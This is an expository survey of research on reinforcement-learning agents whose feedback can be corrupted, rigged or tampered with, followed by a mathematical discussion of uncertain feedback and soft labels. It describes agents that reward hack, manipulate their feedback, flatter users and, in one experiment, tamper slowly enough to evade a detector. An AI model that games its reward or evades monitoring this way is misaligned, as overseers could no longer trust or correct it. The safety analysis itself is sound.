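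## Proofs about agents that can reach states where feedback is corrupt

If an error in the feedback makes a situation look better than it is, the agent will keep returning to it. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy.

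*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes such failures in a single mathematical framework. Another of its examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. If the robot moved around at random, the shower would corrupt only a small share of its data. But a robot that maximises the sensor reading will stay in the shower, and soon nearly all of its data will be wrong.

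This differs from random corruption. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), for example, considers a setting where each reward has a fixed probability of being exposed to an adversary, who may replace it. The agent still gets uncorrupted rewards from every state it visits, so it can learn by going back. In the shower every reading is wrong, so more visits would only repeat the error, and even a median, despite its high breakdown point, would return the false value.

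### The corrupt reward decision process

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which is what people want the agent to maximise, but the agent sees only an observed reward:

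Observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

The function C_s can differ from state to state. For example, it might leave the reward unchanged in the kitchen but turn every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent knows which combinations of rewards and corruption functions are possible, but not which one is real.

Regret here is measured in true reward, not observed reward. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across all the possible worlds.

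### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Everitt and colleagues' first theorem is a "no free lunch" result. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half the maximum.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function inverts the reward before applying the original corruption, so C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The two inversions cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.

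Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the original world would collect a true reward of 90 and the worst would collect 10. A policy that collects G in the original world collects 100 − G in the mirror world, where the best possible total is also 90. Its regret is 90 − G in the original world and G − 10 in the mirror world. These always add up to 80, so at least one of them is at least 40, half of the largest possible regret.

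The robot could distrust the reward it observes in the shower and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward might be the false one and the shower reward accurate. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because it allows observed rewards to be unrelated to true ones.

### When only a few states are corrupt

An obvious assumption is that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues suppose that some states are known to be safe, such as the laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state, and where high rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a fifth have one of at least 0.8, and so on.

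They then consider two agents. One maximises observed reward. The other is closer to value learning because it treats observed rewards only as evidence. It assigns a probability to each possible world, updates on what it sees, and maximises expected true reward, so it gains nothing by fooling its own sensor. But in some easy environments with few corrupt states, both agents have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, the regret is 0.99 per step, which is almost as bad as possible.

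An example with five states shows why. Suppose the observed rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the agent visits every state, then settles in the one with observed reward 1.0. The agent could observe the same rewards in a world where that state's true reward is 0.2 and the true reward of the state observed as 0.2 is 1.0. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and high rewards are as common as before. The agent gets 0.2 per step instead of the 1.0 it could have had, so its regret is 0.8, or 1 − 1/5. If the evidence-based agent's initial beliefs had led it to prefer the state with observed reward 0.8, a similar construction would have made that state the bad one.

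This result concerns the worst case. An agent that maximises expected true reward does as well as possible on average over its own beliefs, and if those beliefs are accurate, it may rarely meet such a case. Everitt and colleagues justify their focus on the worst case by pointing out that in the boat race and the shower, the agent prefers exactly the corrupt states, which would be very unlikely if errors fell at random. This argument is convincing for an agent that chases high readings but weaker for the evidence-based agent, which could in principle have learned beforehand that a perfect score is suspicious. Someone would have to supply that knowledge, though, because the agent can't get it from the rewards.

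### Learning about a state from somewhere else

Both agents fail because they can learn about the shower only by standing in it. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the reward in one of them is inflated, the agent never receives a report that contradicts it. A robot with decoupled feedback could ask someone in the kitchen what the shower is worth. Formally, an agent in state s receives a report on the reward of a randomly drawn state, which may not be s. Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on the state in which the agent receives the report. Reports can be false in at most q states, and all reports received in the other states are correct.

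Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt:

| Type of feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | state 1 is worth 0 | state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

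With decoupled feedback, the answer must be (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both states gave false reports, which the assumption excludes. With ordinary feedback, either report could be false, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both false.

The general theorem shows that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. If q is 2 and the agent observes the shower's reward from five states, at most two observations are false, and the other three agree on the right value. With only four observations, the vote could tie. A further theorem shows that under these conditions the evidence-based agent's average regret per step falls to zero. The same agent failed earlier, and it succeeds here because it has better data.

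The proof shows that learning is possible but doesn't show that it is fast. The agent explores at random until it has received every report in every state. With ten states, four actions and an average of at most five steps to get from any state to any other, the proof's upper bound on the expected exploration time is about 21 billion steps.

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several ways of teaching values. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations in the laboratory can meet it by the first route. Stories can meet it by the second route, because an agent can hear a story about almost any state in almost any place. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goals from their actions, is a borderline case, because an action mostly reveals the value of states the person can easily reach.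 Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which such an agent always misperceives what the person does in one state. The agent wrongly concludes that the person likes being there, and no other state provides evidence against this.

### Where the majority vote breaks down

The assumption that corruption depends on the agent's location suits a faulty sensor that garbles every message received in the shower and none in the kitchen. It does not suit a person who wrongly thinks that the shower is good for the robot, because that person will say so in every room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and misjudged evaluations probably need different assumptions.

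The vote also requires correct sources to agree exactly. Real annotators differ in taste and make mistakes, so five honest people may give five different ratings of the same reply, leaving no majority. An agent could average many ratings from each source, but it would then need to decide how much disagreement is normal, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Shared errors are the most serious problem. If three of the five sources learned about showers from the same faulty manual, the vote returns the wrong answer without any sign of the error. Everitt and colleagues note that even with decoupled feedback, an agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in a consistent way. Annotators' shared preference for long answers is one such error. The condition "more than 2q" therefore gives little assurance of safety until someone shows that q is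 small even when it includes all the sources that may fail together.

Finally, a learner has to use the extra evidence. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the mirror-image argument into a game for language models. Two buttons pay out, and after the fourth round the payouts swap, the scorekeeper starts reporting the opposite of every result, both happen, or neither does. A swap alone produces the same reports as a lying scorekeeper alone. The model then sees one verified result alongside the scorekeeper's report for that round. This is enough to tell the two cases apart, because a scorekeeper who starts lying in this game never stops.

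Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper, but when nothing had changed and the scorekeeper was honest, it called the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time. It always answered correctly when the prompt stated the answer, so the errors came from its inference. The models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, so the error rate may not carry over to newer systems. The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner, and the experiment shows that a real model can fall short of one.

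### Comparing a state with its neighbours

If no second source is available, an agent may be able to check a state's reward against those of similar states. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, which someone must supply. They also assume that corrupt states violate this limit more than any uncorrupted state does. Their algorithm ranks states by how much they violate the limit, then removes the worst ones until the remaining states are consistent with each other. Under these assumptions, it identifies exactly the corrupt states.

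They tested the idea on small grids where the reward rises towards a goal and a few corrupt squares show a reward of 11 instead of their true 6. On the simpler grid, a standard agent collected an observed reward of 73 and a true reward of 48. An agent that discounted these spikes collected 64 of each, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards, though it needed 1.8 times as many episodes to learn. It also reached 64 on a second grid where the best route passed through corrupt squares, a case their optimality theorem doesn't cover.

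The method resembles how Song and colleagues found the drink-driving record, by noticing that it conflicted with similar records. Both approaches can miss corruption when a whole region has inflated rewards, because rewards inside it agree with their neighbours. They can also mistake a true value for a corrupt one where values change abruptly, as when one more step takes a robot off a staircase.

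### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that cannot cross-check its feedback can still limit the damage by optimising less. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the search for the best option with a random choice among good ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a general form, in which the agent draws from the top share of some base distribution, ranked by expected utility. In the simple version that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least a threshold τ, picks one at random and stays there.

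Let |S| be the number of states. Because high rewards are common in an easy environment, at least (1 − τ)|S| states make the list. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least τ, so the expected true reward per step satisfies:

True reward ≥ τ × (1 − q/((1 − τ)|S|))

A high threshold selects better states but leaves a shorter list, in which the corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is τ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives:

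Regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 32 states are on the list. The agent gives up about 3% of the reward by accepting states below the maximum and another 3% through the chance of picking the corrupt one, so its regret is at most about 0.06. The two earlier agents could have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. However, the bound rises quickly, to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

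Randomness helps here only because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser would choose, and not every kind of randomness helps. Many reinforcement learning agents occasionally try a random action, which makes them reach the corrupt state more often if most actions lead there.

Everitt and colleagues ran simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, and with a "softmax" variant that picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. The average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps was:

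| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, τ = 0.2 | Quantilising, τ = 0.5 | Quantilising, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, where its observed reward averaged 0.92. The quantilising agent did far better in most settings, but its results varied widely between runs. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid and guarantees a true reward of at least 0.64, which the agent reached only with four goal tiles. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that at least a fifth of the states are worth 0.8 or more, because at most four of the 25 tiles were. With one goal tile, even picking the goal and the corrupt tile with equal probability would have averaged a reward of 0.45, so the simulated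 agent seems to have chosen less evenly than the one in the proof.

In most real tasks, an agent cannot stay in one good state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version of their agent that chooses among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. They present it only as theory, because its bound is often weak and it would have to estimate the value of every possible policy.

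Later work supports the case for restraint. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and slightly corrects 2022 results by Skalse and colleagues, who call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Given a rich enough choice of policies, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. A reward function that is made more accurate therefore remains hackable until it is equivalent to the true one.

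Under that definition, even a harmless trade-off between two mediocre policies is enough to make a reward hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) counts a flawed reward as hackable only if optimising it gives worse results than some reference policy. It proves that a repair procedure based on feedback can rule this out.

How hard an agent can safely optimise depends on how its errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers a selector that ranks options by a flawed measure and keeps a smaller and smaller share from the top. Stricter selection keeps helping if extreme errors are rarer than extreme quality, but if they are more common, the benefit fades to nothing and can turn into harm. A quantilising agent avoids the most extreme selection, but whoever sets its threshold needs some idea of how common large errors are.

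### Agents that steer what they learn

In the results so far, each state has a fixed corruption function. An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may also be able to influence which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer from either parent as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask first. This can happen even if neither parent lies, because the fault is in the rule that turns their answers into a goal.

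Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function the agent expects to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. The child's rule is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree.

Avoiding rigging is not enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable by the definition. But an agent that swaps them earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

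A riggable process can also make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though the penalty makes asking her worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when, after some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy by the process's own measure is certain to do worse than some other policy on all of them.

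The experiments used Q-learning agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one test both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's world model included this. The agent avoided asking, since without an answer it could count half the banker's reward, and went for the money. By its own measure it earned 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. In another test each parent was equally likely to name either career, and the mother's answer was the correct one. The agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 on average, while the uninfluenceable agent earned 5.0.

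The uninfluenceable agents learn from a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function people would have written and put in an envelope an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what people would have written.

This remedy would require designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking a parent". Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Demski, however, wants a learner that keeps revising what feedback means, partly because people will get the initial set-up wrong. These aims are in tension, and Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to correct.

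### Feedback that the agent can tamper with

An agent might also interfere with its feedback directly. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes rewriting the code that computes the reward, influencing the people who train the agent, and manipulating the inputs to the reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that can rewire its reward will do so if that guarantees more reward than any honest course of action. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two designs from Everitt and his co-authors that remove this incentive. In one, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, which would give rewiring a low score. The other relies on counterfactual evaluation.

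To study tampering in practice, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) extends the corrupt reward decision process so that an agent can ask questions and receive any kind of feedback, not only rewards. In its simulated 3D world, the distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy for this setting. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, and the agent learns to choose the action with the best immediate score. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, performs one, and asks the supervisor to score the other.

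Suppose working deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent reads. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that currently performs each action half the time reads a score inflated by 5 on average, whichever action it asked about. Its scores average 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to work. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the inflation depends on the state the agent reaches but not on the action it asked about, because the inflation then cancels out of the expected update.

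They tested the method on a task in which agents collect apples and unlock a door:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
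| Direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Among the Q-learning agents, most of the improvement came from the switch to approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 26%. An agent that maximises only its immediate score has no incentive to seek future chances to tamper, though it takes those it meets. Decoupling then cut the rate to 12%. The agent that faced a tampering penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. The detector had fired in 98% of episodes when Uesato and colleagues tried it on a separate agent that had not trained against it.

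The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was accurate. Human supervisors would have to judge actions that the agent never performed, which may be harder than judging results. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about inflation too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails when an action raises its own approval score. For example, an assistant that flatters its user might make the user approve of flattery in particular, and asking about a separately drawn action would not cancel that effect.

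*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) brings decoupled approval and counterfactual rewards into one framework that treats the feedback mechanism as a "delicate" part of the environment. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) defines an agent's objective by the condition of the person it cares for, not by reports of that condition, and proves the largest share of report-based signal that this objective can tolerate. The guarantee applies once the agent has the judgements it needs. A model that works from language would first have to identify the need, the person affected and the consequences of its action, and its evidence for all three could be corrupt.

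## The mathematics of feedback given with stated uncertainty

When a teacher who is 90% sure that reply A is better than reply B gives the label "A", the label omits how sure the teacher is. Demski wants people to be able to state their uncertainty when they give feedback, but the standard Bayesian rule, conditioning, does not allow for this. A learner that conditions on E replaces its probability for each hypothesis H with P(H|E), and because P(E|E) is 1, it becomes certain of E. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this assumes an agent that always registers E when E is true and never does when E is false. Human judgements are not that reliable. A learner that conditioned on "A is better" whenever a teacher chose A could never revise that conclusion, which is how one wrong label ruined the learner that assumed perfect labels.

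### Two rules for uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule in 1965. It starts from a list of possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and a new probability qᵢ for each of them. The new probability of any hypothesis H is then:

P′(H) = Σ P(H|Eᵢ)qᵢ

The learner works out what it would believe about H if each possibility were certain, then averages the results, weighting each by its new probability qᵢ. If one of the qᵢ is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

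Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, advocated a different method, virtual evidence, in 1988. Here the report supplies only a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence would be if A were better than if B were. The learner multiplies its odds by that ratio:

New odds of A = old odds of A × likelihood ratio

Suppose a learner assigns a probability of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) to A being better, and a teacher reports 0.9. Under Jeffrey's rule, the learner's new probability is 0.9. If the learner instead treats the report as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, the odds become 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. When a second teacher gives an identical report, Jeffrey's rule leaves the probability at 0.9, while virtual evidence raises the odds to 81 to 4, or a probability of 0.95.

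Either way, the learner also adjusts its related beliefs. For example, it might assign an 80% probability to people liking cautious answers in general if A is better, and 30% if B is better. If its overall probability that people like cautious answers started at 40%, one report raises it to 75% under Jeffrey's rule and 65% with virtual evidence.

A few more cases show how differently the rules behave:

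| Learner's probability before | Teacher's report | After a Jeffrey update | After virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 99.4% |

If a learner gives A a probability of 20%, a report of 50% has no effect as virtual evidence, but Jeffrey's rule moves the learner to 50%. A report of 20% changes nothing under Jeffrey's rule, but as virtual evidence it is a further reason to doubt A. *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) describes both patterns in general terms. Each rule has a reasonable-sounding property, but the two properties conflict. With Jeffrey's rule, a learner gains nothing from hearing what it already predicted, and with Pearl's rule for virtual evidence, it gains nothing from evidence that is equally likely whether or not A is true.

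### What a teacher means by 90%

Jacobs's main example is a disease that affects 1% of people. A test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't, so the chance of disease is 15% after a positive result and about 0.1% after a negative one. Someone reads a patient's result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a chance of disease of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%. Treating the reading as virtual evidence of 4 to 1 gives about 3%. The second figure is lower because only 6% of tests come out positive, so evidence of 4 to 1 raises the probability of a positive result to 20%, whereas Jeffrey's rule sets it at 80%.

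Which answer is right depends on what the 80% describes. If 80 of a clinic's 100 test results are positive and the rates above hold, about 12% of the patients should have the disease. If there is a single result, and the person reading it gets four out of five right in that light, the patient has a 3% chance of having the disease. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs and Stein, 2023) likewise separates the two rules by different notions of likelihood.

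Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule for correction, where the learner adjusts to a new state of affairs, and virtual evidence for improvement, where it combines new information with old. He admits that this guidance is vague. For value learning, it helps to ask what the teacher's number is a probability of. A teacher who says "Nine in ten users prefer A" is reporting a state of affairs, and a learner that trusts the report should adopt the figure. A teacher who says "I am right about nine in ten questions like this one" is describing how strong the evidence is, and the learner should combine it with what it already knows. Jeffrey's rule also fits a teacher who has already considered everything the learner knows, because then the learner has nothing to add.

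A teacher's final degree of belief is harder to interpret, since it depends on where the teacher started. Suppose the learner starts at 0.2 for A and the teacher ends at 0.9. If the teacher also started at 0.2, the teacher's evidence must have favoured A by 36 to 1, and the learner should move to 0.9 as well. If the teacher started at 0.5, the evidence favoured A by only 9 to 1, and the learner should move to 0.69. If the teacher started at 0.8, the evidence favoured A by 2.25 to 1, and the learner should move to 0.36, still favouring B. Developers could ask teachers for the strength of the evidence alone, though many people would probably find that harder to state.

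### Several reports, and the order they arrive in

If one teacher reports a probability of 0.9 and another reports 0.6, a learner that uses Jeffrey's rule ends up with whichever figure came last. A learner that treats the reports as virtual evidence instead multiplies its odds by 9 and by 1.5, so if it started at a probability of 0.2, it ends at 0.77 in either order.

Reports about different questions can also interfere with each other. Suppose a learner thinks that people who want short answers usually want plain language too. It gives a 40% probability to a person wanting both, 40% to neither, and 10% to each one alone. One teacher puts short answers at 60% and another puts plain language at 60%. If the learner applies Jeffrey's rule to short answers first, it ends with 62% for short answers and 60% for plain language. In the opposite order, the figures swap. If it treats the reports as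 virtual evidence instead, both end at 66% in either order. The order of Jeffrey updates doesn't matter if the learner considers the two questions independent, but questions about people's values rarely are.

This is the main reason Demski prefers virtual evidence. A developer who collects feedback from many people does not want the result to depend on who answered last. Demski illustrates the method with an artefact that might have come from ancient aliens. A metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's study of its style favours aliens by 2 to 1. Together they favour an earthly origin by 2 to 1, so someone who began at 3 to 1 for an earthly origin ends at 6 to 1, without needing to understand either expert's methods.

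Order-dependence is sometimes reasonable. If people's preferences change, the latest report should count for more, and Jacobs notes that the order of information matters in human thinking too. But a learner could model such changes explicitly, whereas under Jeffrey's rule the last report overrides earlier ones even if preferences haven't changed.

### How much information a hedged report carries

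Hedged feedback is worth less than confident feedback, and information theory gives the exchange rate. Consider a yes-or-no question on which the learner starts at even odds. The teacher is calibrated, meaning that of all the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% are correct, and likewise for other figures. A report with confidence p then carries:

Information in bits = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

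One bit would settle the question. A report of 70% carries about 0.12 bits, a report of 90% about 0.53, and a report of 99% about 0.92. By this measure, one 90% report is worth between four and five independent 70% reports.

Forcing teachers to give hard labels discards some of this information. A teacher might be 99% sure on half the questions and 70% sure on the other half. If the teacher states these figures, each report carries 0.52 bits on average. If the teacher only names an answer, the learner can't tell which labels are nearly certain and knows only that 84.5% are right. Each label then carries 0.38 bits, so hard labels lose more than a quarter of the information.

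Weak reports add up if they are independent. Each 70% report multiplies the odds by 7/3, so three of them raise the probability from 50% to about 93%. But if the second and third teachers copied the first, the probability should be 70%. Jeffrey's rule gives 70% in both cases, which is too low for independent reports, while virtual evidence gives 93% in both, which is far too high for copies. Neither rule determines whether reports are independent, so someone has to supply that information, for example by recording which annotators discussed a question or relied on the same guidelines.

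### When the stated confidence is wrong

Suppose that a teacher always says 99% but is right only 80% of the time. A learner that takes this figure literally does worse than one that ignores the teacher. We can score each prediction by −log₂ of the probability the learner gave to the correct answer, so lower scores are better. Ignoring the teacher and giving each of two possible answers 50% always scores 1 bit. Treating the teacher's "99%" as 80% averages 0.72 bits. Taking it literally averages 1.34 bits, because the learner gives the correct answer a probability of only 1% in a fifth of cases. A teacher who always says 99% has to be right more than 85% of the time for a learner that takes the figure literally to do better than it would with no teacher.

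The error also shifts influence from teachers who report their uncertainty honestly to teachers who don't. A wrong report made with 99% confidence multiplies the odds against the truth by 99, and it takes six correct, independent reports made with 70% confidence to outweigh it.

A learner that knows the teacher's record can easily correct for overconfidence. If the teacher is right 80% of the time when reporting "99%", the learner treats that report as 4-to-1 evidence and recovers all 0.28 bits of information it contains. But learning the record requires a gold standard to check the teacher's answers against, which may not exist for questions of value. How closely people's stated confidence tracks their accuracy is an empirical question.

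### Soft labels in training

Developers of language models rarely compute Bayesian updates, but they can put stated confidence into the training loss. Let h be the gap between the reward scores of A and B, so the Bradley-Terry model gives A a probability of σ(h). If a teacher reports a probability of p for A, the loss for that record is:

Loss = −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h)

Its slope with respect to h is σ(h) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(h) = p, which means:

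h = log(p/(1 − p))

The loss is lowest at a reward gap h of 0.85 for a report of 70%, 2.2 for 90%, and 4.6 for 99%. A hard label sets p to 1, which makes the slope σ(h) − 1 negative at every gap, so a flexible enough model can always lower the loss by widening the gap. A soft label gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap. In DPO, the same formula applies to the gap in implicit reward.

Conservative DPO has the same form, but it assumes one error rate for the whole dataset. With soft labels, the teacher can set this rate for each record, so an easy comparison can push the scores further apart than a hard one.

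A developer can also use confidence as a sample weight, which multiplies the loss on a hard label. The weight might be 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for a report of 90%, 0.4 for 70% and 0 for 50%. For any positive weight, the loss −(2p − 1) log σ(h) still falls as the gap h grows. A small weight reduces the record's influence relative to other data, but if no other data affect the comparison, the best gap is still infinite.

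The table shows the probability each method eventually gives to A when a model can fit a pair freely and has no other data about it. The virtual evidence method starts from even odds.

| Reports on the pair | Soft label | Weighted hard label | Virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for A | 90% | rises towards 100% | 90% |
| 70% for A, three independent times | 70% | rises towards 100% | 93% |
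| 90% for A and 70% for B | 60% | 67% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | no effect | no effect |

Soft labels resemble Jeffrey's rule in that the stated probability becomes the target, so three independent reports of 70% leave the target at 70%. If the model already gives A a 99% chance of winning, based on other data, a soft label of 90% lowers that estimate, even though the teacher favoured A. This is appropriate if the label p is the share of people who prefer A, which is also what a probability means in the Bradley-Terry model, but less appropriate if p is one teacher's confidence. A teacher may be 99% sure that A is very slightly better, and a soft label of 99% would train the model to score A as far better.

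To treat the report as virtual evidence, a developer can use the likelihood for labels with a known flip rate, setting ρ to 0.1 for a report of 90%. The loss is then −log[0.9σ(h) + 0.1σ(−h)]. This limits the damage from any one mistaken report, but the loss has no minimum at a finite gap, so the model needs a prior or some other restraint. The loss for a soft label does have a minimum at a finite gap, but it treats the teacher's figure as the truth about that pair.

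### Whether uncertain evidence is really certain evidence

Some philosophers doubt that these rules are needed. The teacher may be wrong about A, but the learner can be certain that the teacher reported 0.9, so it could condition on the report itself. To do this, it needs to know how often the teacher gives that report when A is better and when B is better. If the teacher says 0.9 in 18% of cases where A is better and 2% of cases where B is, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1, and ordinary conditioning raises the learner's probability that A is better from 0.2 to 0.69, just as virtual evidence did.

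Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that a similar move is nearly always possible in principle. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates their theorem. A change from old probabilities P to new ones P′ can come from conditioning in some richer set of possibilities exactly when there is a number B such that, for every possibility ω:

P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω)

With finitely many possibilities, this only requires that no possibility go from zero probability to a positive one. The Jeffrey update from 0.2 to 0.9 meets this condition. It can be represented by conditioning on an invented event E that is certain to happen if A is better and has a 1 in 36 chance of happening if B is. The total probability of E is then 0.2 + 0.8/36, or about 0.222, and the probability of A given E is 0.2/0.222 = 0.9. The theorem doesn't require E to be something the learner could describe.

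Huttegger extends the result to a learner whose probability could change in several ways. These changes can all come from conditioning on one of a set of mutually exclusive events if and only if the current probability is a weighted average of the possible future ones. For example, a learner that is at 0.2 and expects to move to either 0.9 or 0.1 must give the move to 0.9 a probability of 1/8, since 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 7/8 = 0.2. If it plans to adopt whatever probability a teacher reports, and expects reports of 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, its expected future probability is 0.5. Since this is higher than its current 0.2, it should either raise its probability now or discount the reports.

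The theorem also has a version for two agents. Suppose one annotator's probability for A would stay between 0.6 and 0.9 whatever evidence they saw, and another's would stay between 0.1 and 0.4. These ranges don't overlap, so the two cannot have started from the same beliefs and only seen different evidence. In value learning, this would suggest that the annotators differ in outlook, and pooling their reports as independent evidence would hide that difference.

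Philosophers disagree about how much superconditioning proves. David Lewis held that an ideal reasoner, who never mistakes the evidence, should always condition, and that Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people. Timothy Williamson considered it a serious and perhaps fatal flaw that Jeffrey's rule lacks a proposition stating the evidence. Huttegger thinks the theorem weakens both criticisms, because a Jeffrey update that satisfies the averaging condition matches what some ideal conditioner would do. Brian Skyrms imagined a machine that does ordinary conditioning in its machine language, while at the level its engineer can inspect, its beliefs seem to shift without a stated reason. Huttegger's condition specifies when this is possible.

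One can almost always make conditioning fit a change of belief after the fact by choosing suitable evidence and starting probabilities. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that this gives a reasoner little guidance beforehand. In one of his examples, two fair coins are tossed out of sight, and a sign announces that at least one landed heads. The chance that both did is then 1/3. If an observer instead sees one of the coins land heads, without knowing which coin it is, the chance is 1/2. The observer learns in both cases that at least one coin landed heads, but the right conclusion depends on how the observer learned it.

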